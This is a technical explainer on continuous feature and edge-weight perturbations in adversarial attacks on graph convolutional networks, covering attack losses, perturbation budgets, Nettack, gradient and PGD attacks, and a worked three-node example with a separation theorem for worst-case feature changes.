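# Continuous perturbations of node features and edge weights in attacks on graph neural networks

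## Graph convolution and the attacker's aims

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model that takes a graph as input. The graph consists of nodes, the edges between them, and usually some numbers that describe each node. A common task is node classification. Given one large graph and the correct labels of a few nodes, the model predicts the labels of the rest. In a citation network, for example, the nodes are papers and the labels could be their research topics.

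An adversarial attack on a GNN is a small, deliberate change to the graph that makes the model predict wrongly. Some changes are all-or-nothing, such as adding or deleting an edge. Others are continuous, such as moving a node's feature from 0.30 to 0.27 or an edge's weight from 1 to 0.9. Attacks involve continuous changes for two reasons. Some graphs contain real-valued numbers that an attacker can change slightly. Also, calculus works on real numbers, so an attacker who wants to delete an edge may first calculate the effect of slightly lowering its weight. In both cases, the effect depends on how the network combines the numbers on nodes and edges.

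### The graph convolutional network

Two matrices describe the graph. Each row of the feature matrix X holds one node's features. The entry A_ij of the adjacency matrix A is the weight of the edge between nodes i and j, or 0 if there is no edge. In an unweighted graph every entry of A is 0 or 1, and in an undirected graph A_ij = A_ji.

The usual target of attacks is the graph convolutional network (GCN), which Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, introduced. One layer of it computes

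H′ = σ(Â H W), where Â = D̃^(−1/2) (A + I) D̃^(−1/2).

- H is the layer's input, with one row per node. In the first layer H = X. The output H′ is the input of the next layer.
- I is the identity matrix. Adding it to A gives every node an edge to itself, a self-loop of weight 1, so that a node's own features enter the mix along with its neighbours'.
- D̃ is a diagonal matrix of degrees. Its entry d_i is the sum of row i of A + I, so it counts the self-loop.
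- Â is the normalised adjacency. Entry by entry, Â_ij = (A + I)_ij / √(d_i d_j).
- W is a matrix of weights that the network learns. All nodes share it.
- σ is an activation function, usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0.

Multiplying by Â mixes each node's row with its neighbours' rows, and multiplying by W then transforms the result. People often call the mixing step an average, though the entries in a row of Â need not add up to 1. Kipf and Welling chose this normalisation for numerical stability. The operator they first derived has eigenvalues between 0 and 2, so stacking many layers of it could make the numbers explode or vanish. They fixed this by adding the self-loops before dividing by the degrees.

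Their standard network has two layers:

Z = softmax(Â ReLU(Â X W₀) W₁).

The softmax turns each node's class scores (logits) into probabilities. Training adjusts W₀ and W₁ to minimise the cross-entropy, the sum of −log(probability of the correct class) over the labelled nodes. With two layers, a node's prediction depends on everything within two steps of it in the graph.

The formula doesn't require the entries of A to be 0 or 1, and Kipf and Welling explicitly allow a weighted matrix. So the network gives a well-defined output for an edge of weight 0.9, even if no such edge could exist in the application.

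### A three-node example

As an example, suppose the graph is a path of three nodes, 1–2–3, with edges of weight 1. Each node has one feature, given by x = (0.5, 0.3, −0.4). The network is one linear layer with no activation function and a single weight W = 1. A node's score is then its entry of Âx, and the predicted class is positive if the score is above 0 and negative if it is below.

Node 2's score works out as follows.

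1. With self-loops, the degrees are d₁ = 2, d₂ = 3 and d₃ = 2.
2. Row 2 of Â is therefore 1/√6 ≈ 0.408 for node 1, 1/3 ≈ 0.333 for node 2 itself, and 1/√6 ≈ 0.408 for node 3.
3. The contributions are 0.408 × 0.5 = 0.204 from node 1, 0.333 × 0.3 = 0.100 from node 2, and 0.408 × (−0.4) = −0.163 from node 3.
4. They add up to about 0.141, so the network puts node 2 in the positive class.

The same calculation gives about 0.372 for node 1 and −0.078 for node 3. If the correct label for node 2 is "positive", an attacker has to lower its score by slightly more than 0.141.

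### When the attack happens

In an evasion attack the attacker changes the input of a model that is already trained. The weights stay as they were. In a poisoning attack the change comes before training, and the network learns its weights from the altered graph. Writing L for the attacker's loss, f for the network and θ for its weights, both attacks look for

the allowed graph (A′, X′) that maximises L(f_θ(A′, X′)),

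and they differ in θ. For evasion, θ comes from training on the clean graph. For poisoning, it comes from training on (A′, X′), so every candidate change calls for a new training run, which makes poisoning a bilevel problem. In the three-node example the weight stays at 1 whatever the attacker does, so attacks on it are evasion attacks.

Whether evasion or poisoning is the realistic setting depends on how the owner uses the model. In node classification, the whole graph, including the unlabelled nodes, is usually available during training, which is called the transductive setting. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, argued that evasion is unrealistic here because the owner would train on the manipulated data anyway. Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, make the weaker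 claim that poisoning matters most for transductive learning and evasion for inductive learning, where the trained model is applied to unseen data. They also regard evasion as easier for the attacker, since the model stays fixed.

### Whose prediction the attacker wants to change

A targeted attack aims at one chosen node, while an untargeted attack aims to lower accuracy over many nodes at once, with one shared budget of changes. The survey *Deep Learning on Graphs* (2018) uses these terms, while other papers write "local" and "global" for the same distinction. In work on image classifiers, however, "untargeted" usually means that the attacker accepts any wrong class, and some graph papers use it in that sense too.

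An attacker may not control the nodes it wants to affect. Zügner and colleagues therefore distinguish the target from the attacker nodes, whose features and edges the attacker controls. They call an attack direct if the target is the only attacker node, and an influencer attack if the attacker controls only other nodes. The three-node path shows why an influencer attack can work. Node 3's feature enters node 2's score with weight 0.408, which is more than the 0.333 on node 2's own feature. On real graphs, influencer attacks do much less damage than direct ones. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* reports that, on a citation graph, a retrained GCN correctly classified 90% of the target nodes before any attack, 67% after an influencer attack and 1% after a direct attack.

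### What the attacker knows

In the full-knowledge, or white-box, setting, the attacker knows the graph, the labels, the architecture and the learned weights. Few real attackers know all of this, but researchers assume it because an attack gives only an upper bound on a model's robustness, and a better-informed attacker gives a tighter bound.

An attacker with partial knowledge can train a surrogate model, compute the attack on it, and hope that the changes carry over to the real target. The best-known surrogate, from Zügner and colleagues, is the two-layer GCN without the ReLU. Removing the ReLU lets the two weight matrices combine into one, W = W₀W₁, so the class scores become Â²XW. The softmax is also unnecessary, since it does not change which class has the highest score. The resulting model is linear in X and still passes information across two steps of the graph.

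Such a crude copy is good enough for many purposes. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* reports direct attacks computed on the linear surrogate and then tried on three other models, each trained afresh on the altered graph. The models were a GCN, a column network, which is another graph-convolution design, and DeepWalk, which learns a description of each node from random walks without using labels. The share of targets classified correctly fell from 84% to 17% on the column network and from 82% to 2% on DeepWalk. The attack also did significant damage when it was given only the tenth of the graph nearest to the target. All these attacks were allowed to change the graph structure, so we can infer little from the figures about how well small feature changes transfer.

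### Attack losses

The attacker would like to maximise the number of wrong predictions. That number moves in jumps and has no useful gradient, so gradient-based attacks maximise a smoother loss in its place. Let y be a node's correct class, z_c its score for class c and p_c the corresponding probability. The margin is

m = z_y − max z_c, with the maximum over all classes c other than y.

A positive margin means a correct prediction and a negative one a mistake. If the "negative" class in the three-node example has a fixed score of 0, node 2's margin is its score, 0.141. The common losses are:

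- cross-entropy: −log p_y
- margin loss: −m
- Carlini–Wagner loss, after an earlier attack on image classifiers: min(−m, 0), which stops growing once the prediction is wrong
- tanh margin: −tanh(m), which flattens out in both directions.

Sign conventions vary between papers. *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) minimises its losses instead of maximising them, and computes the margin from probabilities. *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) uses "margin" for what is −m here.

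A higher cross-entropy does not always mean a more successful attack, even on a single node, though cross-entropy is the obvious choice of objective because it is already the training loss. Suppose a node has three possible classes. If the correct class has probability 0.45 and the others have 0.50 and 0.05, the prediction is wrong and the cross-entropy is 0.80. If the correct class has 0.36 and the others have 0.32 each, the prediction is right, but the cross-entropy is 1.02. An attacker maximizing cross-entropy would therefore prefer the second outcome, in which the attack failed. For this reason, Mujkanovic and colleagues recommend the margin loss for attacks on a single node.

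Attacking many nodes with a shared budget creates a further problem. In a hypothetical two-class task with three nodes, the attacker has enough budget to lower the margin of one node by 0.5. The table gives the resulting gain in each loss.

| Node | Margin before and after | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | Carlini–Wagner | tanh margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, already wrong | −2.0 → −2.5 | 0.452 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.023 |
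| Q, barely right | 0.2 → −0.3 | 0.256 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.489 |
| R, safely right | 3.0 → 2.5 | 0.030 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.008 |

Only Q is worth attacking, because only Q's prediction changes. Cross-entropy gives the most weight to P, which the model already misclassifies. With two classes, its slope in the margin is −1/(1 + e^m), which is steepest where the margin is most negative. The plain margin loss has the same slope at all three nodes. The Carlini–Wagner loss gives P no weight but directs the attack to R, where the budget is too small to change the prediction. The tanh margin directs the attack to Q, because tanh is steepest at 0 and Q's margin is closest to 0.

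Geisler and colleagues found the same pattern on PubMed, a citation graph of 19,717 papers. When they attacked a single-layer GCN with a budget of 1% of the edges, much of the budget under cross-entropy went to nodes that the clean model already misclassified. The choice of loss also affected accuracy. After a greedy gradient attack that changed 5% of the edges of the Cora-ML citation graph, a standard GCN's accuracy was 77.1% with cross-entropy and 71.7% with the tanh margin.

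A simpler fix is to keep cross-entropy but count only the nodes that the model still classifies correctly. This masked cross-entropy did slightly better in the same test, at 71.3%. It hardly helped in attacks that take many gradient steps and scale the changes back to the budget after each one. Geisler and colleagues plausibly suggest that once a node is misclassified, it drops out of the loss, so no gradient maintains its edge changes while the scaling keeps shrinking them, and after a few steps the model classifies the node correctly again. The tanh margin, by contrast, still gives a weak gradient for nodes just past the boundary.

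The choice of loss has the clearest effect with small budgets and on directed graphs. With large budgets, the losses behave more alike. Changing an undirected edge affects the nodes at both ends, and extra layers spread the change further, so the attack also hits nodes that the loss did not single out.

### The citation datasets

Most of the experiments use a few citation networks, in which nodes are papers, edges are citations, classes are topics, and features record which words a paper uses. Kipf and Welling give the sizes of Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed. Zügner and colleagues give the edge count for Cora-ML. *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* (Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani, 2026) gives the rest of the Cora-ML row and the feature types.

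| Dataset | Nodes | Edges | Classes | Features | Feature values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 5,429 | 7 | 1,433 | binary |
| Cora-ML | 2,810 | 7,981 | 7 | 2,879 | real-valued (disputed) |
| CiteSeer | 3,327 | 4,732 | 6 | 3,703 | binary |
| PubMed | 19,717 | 44,338 | 3 | 500 | real-valued |

A binary feature is 1 if the word occurs in the paper and 0 otherwise. PubMed's features are TF-IDF values, which grow with how often a word occurs in the paper and shrink with how many papers use it. The edges are unweighted in all four datasets, so a citation of weight 0.9 has no meaning in the data.

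Mafi and colleagues treat Cora-ML's features as continuous, while Zügner and colleagues and Mujkanovic and colleagues treat them as binary. These are most likely different encodings of the same text, but the meaning of a "small feature change on Cora-ML" depends on which one a paper uses. During preprocessing, Kipf and Welling rescale each node's feature vector, so even a 0/1 feature can reach the first layer as some other real number.

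Dataset sizes also differ between papers. Zügner and colleagues keep only the largest connected component of each graph, which cuts CiteSeer to 2,110 nodes. They also label 20% of the nodes, whereas Kipf and Welling train on 20 nodes per class. Because of these differences, accuracies from the two set-ups are not directly comparable.

### Nettack and the case against gradients

Zügner and colleagues built Nettack on their linear surrogate. It was the first attack on GCN-type models to change both edges and features. It treats the graph as discrete, so edges and features are 0 or 1 and the budget is a count of flips. Extra conditions keep the distribution of node degrees close to the original and rule out words that would look odd beside a paper's other words. Zügner and colleagues judged ordinary gradient methods "not suited" to such data. A gradient describes the effect of an infinitesimal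 change, but these edges and features can only flip between 0 and 1.

Nettack computes the surrogate's loss after each allowed flip, makes the flip that raises it most, and repeats until the budget runs out. A formula for updating Â² after a single edge change keeps this fast. Nettack does use a gradient for features. The surrogate's scores are linear in X, so the gradient of the difference between two fixed classes' scores gives the exact effect of flipping a feature. The objection to using gradients therefore applies mainly to edges, which affect the scores through the normalisation and the square of Â.

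*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* compares the gradient for individual edges with the true change in the loss, and the two often differ even in sign. The paper also compares its own attack, Nettack, with an adapted version of the fast gradient sign method, a gradient attack from image classification that needs little computation. The gap was small on the citation graph, where a GCN still classified 3% of the targets correctly after the gradient attack and 1% after Nettack, but large on a network of political blogs, where the figures were 41% and 6%. These results count against one simple way of using gradients on edges, but leave open whether a more careful one would do better.

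Nettack is still a standard baseline, and *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (2026) includes it among the attacks it compares. The earlier conclusion about gradients was overturned within a year, when Xu and colleagues used a continuous relaxation, letting each edge decision take any value between 0 and 1, and ran gradient descent on the result. They reported stronger attacks than the best existing ones at the same budget.

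## What counts as a continuous perturbation

Attacks on graphs can use real numbers as the data being changed, as a temporary stand-in for discrete choices, or only in a gradient that ranks those choices. A successful attack means something different in each case.

### Three uses of real numbers

In a real-valued attack, the data are real numbers, the attacker changes them by real amounts, and the model receives the changed values. Xu, Lanier and colleagues (2024), in *Attacks on Node Attributes in Graph Neural Networks*, built a graph with real-valued node features from a collection of texts. The language model BERT turns each text into an embedding of 768 real numbers, and an edge joins two texts if their embeddings are similar enough. The attacker leaves the edges unchanged and adds a small vector to the embeddings of the best-connected nodes.

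In a relaxed attack, the data are discrete, and fractions appear only during the attacker's calculation. For example, the 2019 edge attack by Xu and colleagues has one variable s_ij for each pair of nodes, where 1 means flipping the pair (adding the edge if it is absent, deleting it if it is present) and 0 means leaving it unchanged. The attack lets s_ij take any value from 0 to 1, optimizes the values by projected gradient descent (PGD), and then uses them as probabilities to sample a 0 or 1 for each pair. On the three-node path, s₁₂ = 0.6 corresponds to an edge 1–2 of weight 0.4, but the model under attack never receives that fractional edge.

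In a gradient-ranked attack, every graph is discrete from start to finish, and the gradient only helps to choose the next flip. The best-known example is the fast gradient attack (FGA), which Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Fast Gradient Attack on Network Embedding*. It repeats three steps:

1. Compute the derivative of the target node's loss with respect to every entry of A, and average the derivatives for (i, j) and (j, i).
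2. Take the pair with the largest absolute derivative, skipping any pair whose derivative calls for adding an edge that already exists or deleting one that doesn't.
3. Add or delete that whole edge. Stop once K edges have changed.

The reasoning behind step 2 is a first-order estimate, which in *The Confidence Trap* (2026) has the form

ΔL ≈ (∂L/∂A_ij) · M_ij,

where M_ij is 1 for an addition and −1 for a deletion. GradArgmax, as Fang, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Quantifying the Noise of Structural Perturbations on Graph Adversarial Attacks*, also flips the edge with the largest gradient.

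On the three-node path, the attacker wants to lower node 2's score of 0.141. The score changes at a rate of −0.163 per unit of weight on edge 2–3, 0.113 on edge 1–2 and −0.010 on the absent edge 1–3. Edge 2–3 has the steepest slope, but lowering the score through it requires raising its weight above 1. An attacker could do this if the weights were real-valued, such as traffic volumes. It is impossible in an unweighted graph, so FGA skips that edge and deletes edge 1–2. The estimated drop is 0.113, but the true drop is 0.191, which takes the score to −0.050 and changes the prediction.

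As this example shows, FGA's estimates can be well off. At worst, the attacker picks a poor edge, because the altered graph is always legitimate and the attacker can run the model on it to check the effect. A relaxed attack is riskier because its apparent success may depend on fractional edges that disappear in the final conversion. Only the result after conversion shows whether the attack worked.

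Some papers use more than one of these approaches. Mafi and colleagues convert their feature attack into whole flips when they attack single nodes on Cora. But when they test their defence, they add the real-valued perturbation directly to Cora's binary features, and the accuracy of an undefended GCN falls from 82.7% to 16.0%. This drop shows how sensitive the network is to real-valued input, but not how much damage someone could do by changing the words in Cora's papers.

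### The size of a change

A perturbation set usually contains every change whose size is at most a budget ε. The table lists the common measures of size for a change δ with entries δ_i. The last column shows the budget an attacker needs to lower node 2's score to 0 by changing features on the three-node path.

| Measure | Definition | Budget needed |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | number of non-zero entries | 1 |
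| ℓ1 | sum of the absolute values \|δ_i\| | 0.345 |
| ℓ2 | square root of the sum of δ_i² | 0.211 |
| ℓ∞ | largest absolute value \|δ_i\| | 0.122 |

The features of nodes 1, 2 and 3 enter the score with weights 0.408, 0.333 and 0.408. The attacker does best under an ℓ1 limit by putting the whole change on node 1 or node 3. Under an ℓ∞ limit, every feature can change by the full ε, so the attacker changes all three. For a matrix such as ΔX, the Frobenius norm ‖ΔX‖_F is the ℓ2 norm of all its entries treated as one vector.

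The same ε therefore allows much stronger attacks under some norms than under others, and the difference grows with the number of features. For an embedding of 768 numbers, an ℓ∞ limit of 0.1 permits a change of ℓ2 length up to 0.1 × √768 ≈ 2.8. With ε = 0.1 at each attacked node, Xu, Lanier and colleagues report an accuracy of 95.5% under ℓ1, 83.3% under ℓ2 and 30.3% under ℓ∞ on their text graph. The geometry predicts this order, but the exact figures are less reliable. All are multiples of 1/66, so the test set may have had only 66 nodes. Under ℓ2, accuracy also rose from 62.1% to 66.7% when ε grew from 0.2 to 0.3. Every change allowed at 0.2 is also allowed at 0.3, so the attack at 0.3 missed a stronger perturbation.

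The choice of norm does not depend on whether the data are real-valued. In *IGA-LWP* (2026), the data are real-valued edge weights and the model predicts the weights of missing links, but the budget is the number of weights the attacker can change. A count does not limit the size of each change, so it needs a second condition on the values.

### Limits on nodes, values and edges

A budget can apply to each node or to the whole graph. A whole-graph budget lets the attacker concentrate the entire perturbation on one node, while a per-node budget of r permits a total Frobenius norm of up to r√N on a graph of N nodes. Many papers impose both. In *Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks* (2019), the attacker may flip at most q binary features at any one node and at most Q in total. *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations* (2019) covers the same two limits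 for edges. In its CiteSeer experiment, the whole-graph budget made more difference when the per-node limit was loose, as one would expect, since a tight per-node limit keeps the total down.

A box limit keeps each entry between a minimum and a maximum. For relaxed edges, the box is 0 to 1. For real-valued features, it often runs from the smallest to the largest value in the entire original feature matrix.

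Edge weights raise three more questions.

- Must the change be symmetric? In an undirected graph, each edge occupies two entries of A. Xu and colleagues count the pair once. In *PEANUT* (2026), an attack that adds new nodes, each connection counts twice, so the smallest possible attack with n new nodes costs 2n. A budget of 10 can therefore mean ten edges or five.
- Can a weight be negative? Mafi and colleagues assume non-negative weights, while the basic version of PEANUT has no such restriction.
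- Can absent edges receive weight? Cora has 5,429 edges but 3,665,278 pairs of nodes, so this decision multiplies the number of variables by 675.

### Flips and the Frobenius norm

For binary features, a Frobenius budget has an exact connection to a count of flips. A flip from 0 to 1 is a change of 1, and a flip from 1 to 0 is a change of −1. Either one adds exactly 1 to the sum of squares, so

‖ΔX‖_F² = ‖ΔX‖₀ = number of flips.

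Every pattern of up to Γ flips lies in the Frobenius ball of radius √Γ, so a Frobenius budget of 10 corresponds to 100 flips. The ball is therefore a true relaxation, and the greatest damage within it is at least as great as the greatest damage from flips. This is useful for proofs because a prediction that stays the same under every change in the ball also stays the same under every allowed pattern of flips.

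That bound can be very loose, because the ball also contains changes that are very different from flips. One raises a single entry from 0 to 10, and another changes all 3,880,564 entries of Cora's feature matrix by about 0.005 each. If we assume for simplicity that the loss rises at the same rate g for every entry, 100 flips raise it by 100g, while the tiny changes together raise it by about 19,700g, 197 times as much.

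For flips, the ℓ1 norm also equals the count, so a tighter alternative is to require the absolute changes to add up to at most Γ and keep every feature between 0 and 1. In the example just given, the attacker then gains at most 100g. More generally, if the loss is linear, at least one of the best solutions in this set consists only of whole flips. Xu and colleagues' relaxation for edges has the same form.

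The guarantee covers only the set of allowed changes. Mafi and colleagues also remove the ReLU from the network, and the simplified problem doesn't always give an upper bound on the damage to the original network, although they argue that it does. One counterexample is a single node with one feature x, two hidden units with weights 1 and −1, and an output that adds the two units. Without the ReLU the output is x − x = 0 whatever the attacker does, but with the ReLU it is |x|, which the attacker can change.

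### How large is a budget of 10?

Mafi and colleagues use a Frobenius budget of 10 on graphs of very different sizes. Spread over Cora's 2,708 nodes, it allows an average change of 10/√2708 ≈ 0.19 per node, where "average" means root mean square. On PubMed, which has 19,717 nodes, the same budget allows only 0.07. (Their attack doesn't actually spread the budget evenly, since it gives more to nodes with more neighbours.)

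Whether 0.19 is large depends on how the owner normalised the features. For example, a paper that contains 16 of the vocabulary words has a binary feature vector with sixteen 1s.

| Treatment of the feature vector | Its ℓ2 length | 0.19 as a share of that length |
|---|---|---|
| left as 0s and 1s | 4 | 5% |
| divided by its length | 1 | 19% |
| divided by its sum | 0.25 | 77% |

So the same budget could be a minor disturbance or could replace most of the information in the features.

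After normalisation, the Frobenius norm also no longer determines the number of flips. If a paper's 16-word vector is divided by its sum, adding a seventeenth word changes the old entries from 1/16 to 1/17 and creates a new entry of 1/17. The change has norm 0.06 instead of 1. If all of Cora's papers had 16 words, an attacker could add a word to every one of them for a Frobenius norm of about 3.2. On the raw features, a budget of 10 allows 100 added words across the graph. A budget is easier to interpret when a paper reports it as a fraction of ‖X‖_F and states the normalisation.

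### Combining features and edges

An attacker who can change both features and edges needs a rule for combining two quantities with different units. Abbahaddou, Ennadir and colleagues (2024), in *Bounding the Expected Robustness of Graph Neural Networks*, use a weighted sum:

α‖A − A′‖ + β‖X − X′‖ < ε.

The weights α and β determine how much the two kinds of change count relative to each other. Setting both to 1 does not treat them equally. Flipping one edge in an undirected graph changes the adjacency matrix by √2 ≈ 1.41 in Frobenius norm. Suppose each paper has 16 words and the owner divides each feature vector by its sum. Replacing all the words in one paper then changes the feature matrix by only 0.35, and an attacker would have to replace all the words in 16 papers to reach 1.41, the same as flipping one edge.

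Abbahaddou and colleagues write the matrix norm in their distance as ‖·‖₂, which for matrices normally means the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. Adding one edge gives a spectral norm of 1, and so does adding a thousand edges that share no nodes. With that norm, the distance doesn't count edges, although they liken it to the edit distance, which does.

They study feature-only attacks with α = 0 and β = 1. Taken literally, α = 0 leaves edge changes unrestricted, so this case also needs the condition A′ = A. The cost model in *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* (2023) avoids this problem. It assigns separate costs to adding a feature, deleting a feature, adding an edge and deleting an edge, and an infinite cost forbids the change.

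With separate budgets for features and edges, there is no need to decide how much feature change equals a given edge change. The attacker can also use both budgets in full, whereas under a weighted sum every edge change leaves less for the features. Separate budgets seem the better default unless the application provides a real basis for weighting the two, such as the price of a fake account compared with the effort of editing a profile.

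### Values that real data cannot contain

Even a small change that satisfies all these limits may be impossible in practice. PubMed's TF-IDF features are real numbers, but they come from whole-number word counts. Suppose a word occurs three times in a paper and has the value 0.30. If the value is proportional to the count and everything else stays fixed, an author can change it to 0.20 or 0.40 but not to 0.27. Adding the word to a paper that didn't have it also makes the word less rare, which lowers its value in the other papers that contain it. An attacker who can edit the table of computed features can enter 0.27 directly, but one who can only edit text has to look for text that produces a useful value.

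A weight of 0.01 on an absent edge might describe a real but minor connection in a traffic network, but in a citation network it can only be an intermediate value in a relaxed attack. Weights this small can still do harm when there are many of them. If every absent edge in Cora received a weight of 0.01, each node would gain about 27 units of edge weight from nodes that aren't its neighbours, compared with an average of 4 from its real neighbours. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.01 allows this, whereas a limit on the total weight would rule it out.

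Negative weights can make the GCN formula undefined. On the three-node path, a weight of −0.5 on edge 1–2 still gives node 2 a valid score, −0.320. At −1, node 1's degree is 0 and the normalisation divides by zero. Below −1, the degree is negative and the normalisation takes its square root. Other networks may accept negative weights. PEANUT assumes that the model uses the matrix as given. If the owner's software first sets negative entries to 0, it removes part of the attack.

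Text embeddings are the hardest case, because there is no simple description of which vectors real texts can produce. Xu, Lanier and colleagues motivate their attack with a social-media user who controls the wording of a comment, but the attack changes the embedding's 768 numbers directly and never produces a comment. In *Intruding with Words*, Lei, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested how much it matters whether real text can produce the vectors used in attacks that add fake nodes. Earlier attacks let the new features take any values within a box. The language model they used, GTR, produces only vectors of length 1, which make up a tiny part of that box, so they rescaled each vector to length 1 after every update. They then used a second model to turn the vectors into text, and embedded that text again.

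The attack lost much of its strength when the embeddings were turned into text, more on Cora than on PubMed. On Cora, a GCN's accuracy fell from 87.2% to 31.1% under the best attack on the embeddings, but only to about 66% under the best attack using text. On PubMed, it fell from 87.9% to 38.3% and 58.6% respectively. The generated text's embeddings had a cosine similarity to the intended ones of only 0.14 on Cora and 0.06 on PubMed, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. Adding a term to the objective that favours embeddings resembling those of normal text raised the similarity to 0.67 and 0.59, but the generated text was still incoherent. On PubMed, the higher similarity hardly changed the drop in accuracy, so much of the remaining effect may come from adding strange documents to the graph, whatever their exact embeddings.

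Binary word features are easier to realise, because a text that contains the required words and avoids the forbidden ones has exactly the intended features. Lei and colleagues chose the words with a gradient-ranked attack and asked a language model to write the text. As the list of required words grew, the language model omitted more of them, and on Cora and CiteSeer the attack worked best with about 10% of the vocabulary. The result also depended on how the owner encoded the text. In one version of the attack on Cora, accuracy fell from 86.5% to 48.3% with binary word features, but only from 87.2% to 78.2% with GTR embeddings of the same fake texts.

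## How a feature perturbation spreads through the graph

In a GCN, a change to one node's features also affects the nodes around it. Without the ReLU, a short formula gives the total effect exactly. Several feature attacks are derived directly from this formula, and their results show how well it describes networks with a ReLU.

### The linearised response

Suppose the attacker replaces X with X + ΔX. Without the ReLU, the first layer computes

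Â(X + ΔX)W₀ = ÂXW₀ + ÂΔXW₀,

so its output changes by ÂΔXW₀. The next layer multiplies that change by Â on the left and by W₁ on the right. After L layers,

change in the class scores = Â^L ΔX W, where W = W₀W₁⋯W_(L−1).

The original features X do not appear in the formula, so in this linear model a perturbation shifts the scores by the same amount whatever the values of X.

The entry (Â^L)_ij measures the influence of node j on node i. It is the sum of all L-step walks from j to i, including those that use self-loops, with each walk weighted by the product of its entries in Â. On the three-node path with two layers, the row for node 1 is (0.417, 0.340, 0.167). The last entry is the influence of node 3, which has no edge to node 1 but reaches it through node 2 with weight 0.408 × 0.408 ≈ 0.167. With one layer, node 3 has no influence on node 1.

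In a real two-layer GCN, each hidden unit at each node is either on (its input is positive) or off. If the perturbation is too small to switch any unit, the exact response is

Â(M ∘ (ÂΔXW₀))W₁,

where M contains 1 for each unit that is on and 0 for each unit that is off, and ∘ multiplies entry by entry. The linearised formula treats every unit as on. It still has the right routes through the graph, but it can misjudge how much of the change gets through the hidden layer.

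### The smallest change that flips node 2

With one layer and W = 1, the response on the three-node path is just Âδ, where δ lists the changes to the three features. To flip node 2, whose score is 0.141, the attacker needs a δ for which

0.408δ₁ + 0.333δ₂ + 0.408δ₃ < −0.141.

The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ budgets given earlier follow from this condition. Under an ℓ2 limit, the best δ points opposite to node 2's row of Â. The row has ℓ2 length 0.667, so a δ of length ε lowers the score by 0.667ε, and the prediction flips at ε = 0.141/0.667 ≈ 0.211. Under an ℓ∞ limit, the best δ lowers the score by (0.408 + 0.333 + 0.408)ε = 1.150ε, and the prediction flips at ε = 0.141/1.150 ≈ 0.122.

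The same division works for any linear model. With more than two classes, the attacker repeats it for each wrong class and picks the one that requires the smallest perturbation.

### One gradient step, and many

An attacker can find these directions without knowing the formula, by taking the gradient G of the attack loss with respect to X. Two one-step attacks use it as follows:

- The fast gradient method (FGM) takes ΔX = εG/‖G‖_F, which suits an ℓ2 or Frobenius limit.
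- The fast gradient sign method takes ΔX = ε·sign(G), which suits an ℓ∞ limit.

On the path with the margin loss, G is −(0.408, 0.333, 0.408). A sign step with ε = 0.123 changes the features to (0.377, 0.177, −0.523) and node 2's score to −0.0006. One step is enough because the gradient of a linear model is the same everywhere.

With a ReLU, the gradient changes whenever a hidden unit switches on or off. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore computes it again and again:

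1. Start from ΔX = 0 or from a random point in the perturbation set.
2. Compute the gradient at X + ΔX and take a step of fixed length along it.
3. Return to the nearest allowed point. For a Frobenius limit, this means multiplying ΔX by ε/‖ΔX‖_F if it has become too long. For an ℓ∞ limit, it means clipping every entry to between −ε and ε.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, and keep the perturbation with the highest loss.

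PGD can miss a successful attack even when it takes many steps. Suppose a node has one feature, x = 0.05, and its score is 0.2 − 0.5·ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(−x). The score is 0.175, and the attacker may change x by up to 0.2. Lowering x to −0.15 would lower the score to −0.1 and flip the prediction. But PGD from the original point follows the gradient and raises x, which lowers the score only to 0.075. PGD from a random point succeeds whenever the starting x is negative, which happens 37.5% of the time, so five random starts give about a 90% chance of at least one success.

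In one experiment, Mafi and colleagues ran PGD for 40 steps from each of five random starts. With a Frobenius budget of 10, each step had length 0.5, so a run could travel up to 20 units, the diameter of the ball of allowed perturbations.

### The separation theorem

An attacker who wants to disturb the whole graph might ask which ΔX moves all the class scores the most. For the linearised network, Mafi and colleagues prove that the answer has a closed form. Under the limit ‖ΔX‖_F ≤ ε, the size of Â^L ΔX W is largest for

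ΔX* = ε u w₁ᵀ.

Here u has one entry per node, u_i = √d_i / √(d₁ + … + d_N), where d_i is the degree of node i, including its self-loop. The vector w₁ has one entry per feature and is the top left singular vector of W, the unit-length feature change that moves the scores most. The matrix ΔX* has rank one, so every node's features change in the same direction w₁, by different amounts. Mafi and colleagues call this a separation principle because u depends only on the graph and w₁ only on the weights W.

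Their proof expands the perturbation in eigenvectors, but a shorter proof is possible. Here ‖·‖ denotes the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector, and σ₁ = ‖W‖.

1. For any allowed ΔX, ‖Â^L ΔX W‖ ≤ ‖Â^L‖ · ‖ΔX‖_F · ‖W‖ ≤ ‖Â^L‖ εσ₁.
2. Â has the same eigenvalues as D̃^(−1)(A + I), whose entries are non-negative and whose rows add up to 1. Multiplying a vector by that matrix replaces each entry with a weighted average, so no eigenvalue exceeds 1 in absolute value. Since Â is symmetric, ‖Â^L‖ ≤ 1, and no perturbation can achieve more than εσ₁.
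3. Direct multiplication gives Âu = u, so u passes through any number of layers unchanged. The response to ΔX* is therefore εu(w₁ᵀW), which has size exactly εσ₁.

The same argument works if we measure the response by its Frobenius norm.

The three-node path has three basic patterns of feature change. Each layer multiplies each pattern by a fixed factor.

| Change to nodes 1, 2 and 3 | Factor per layer | Factor after two layers |
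|---|---|---|
| (0.535, 0.655, 0.535) | 1 | 1 |
| (0.707, 0, −0.707) | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| (0.463, −0.756, 0.463) | −1/6 | 1/36 |

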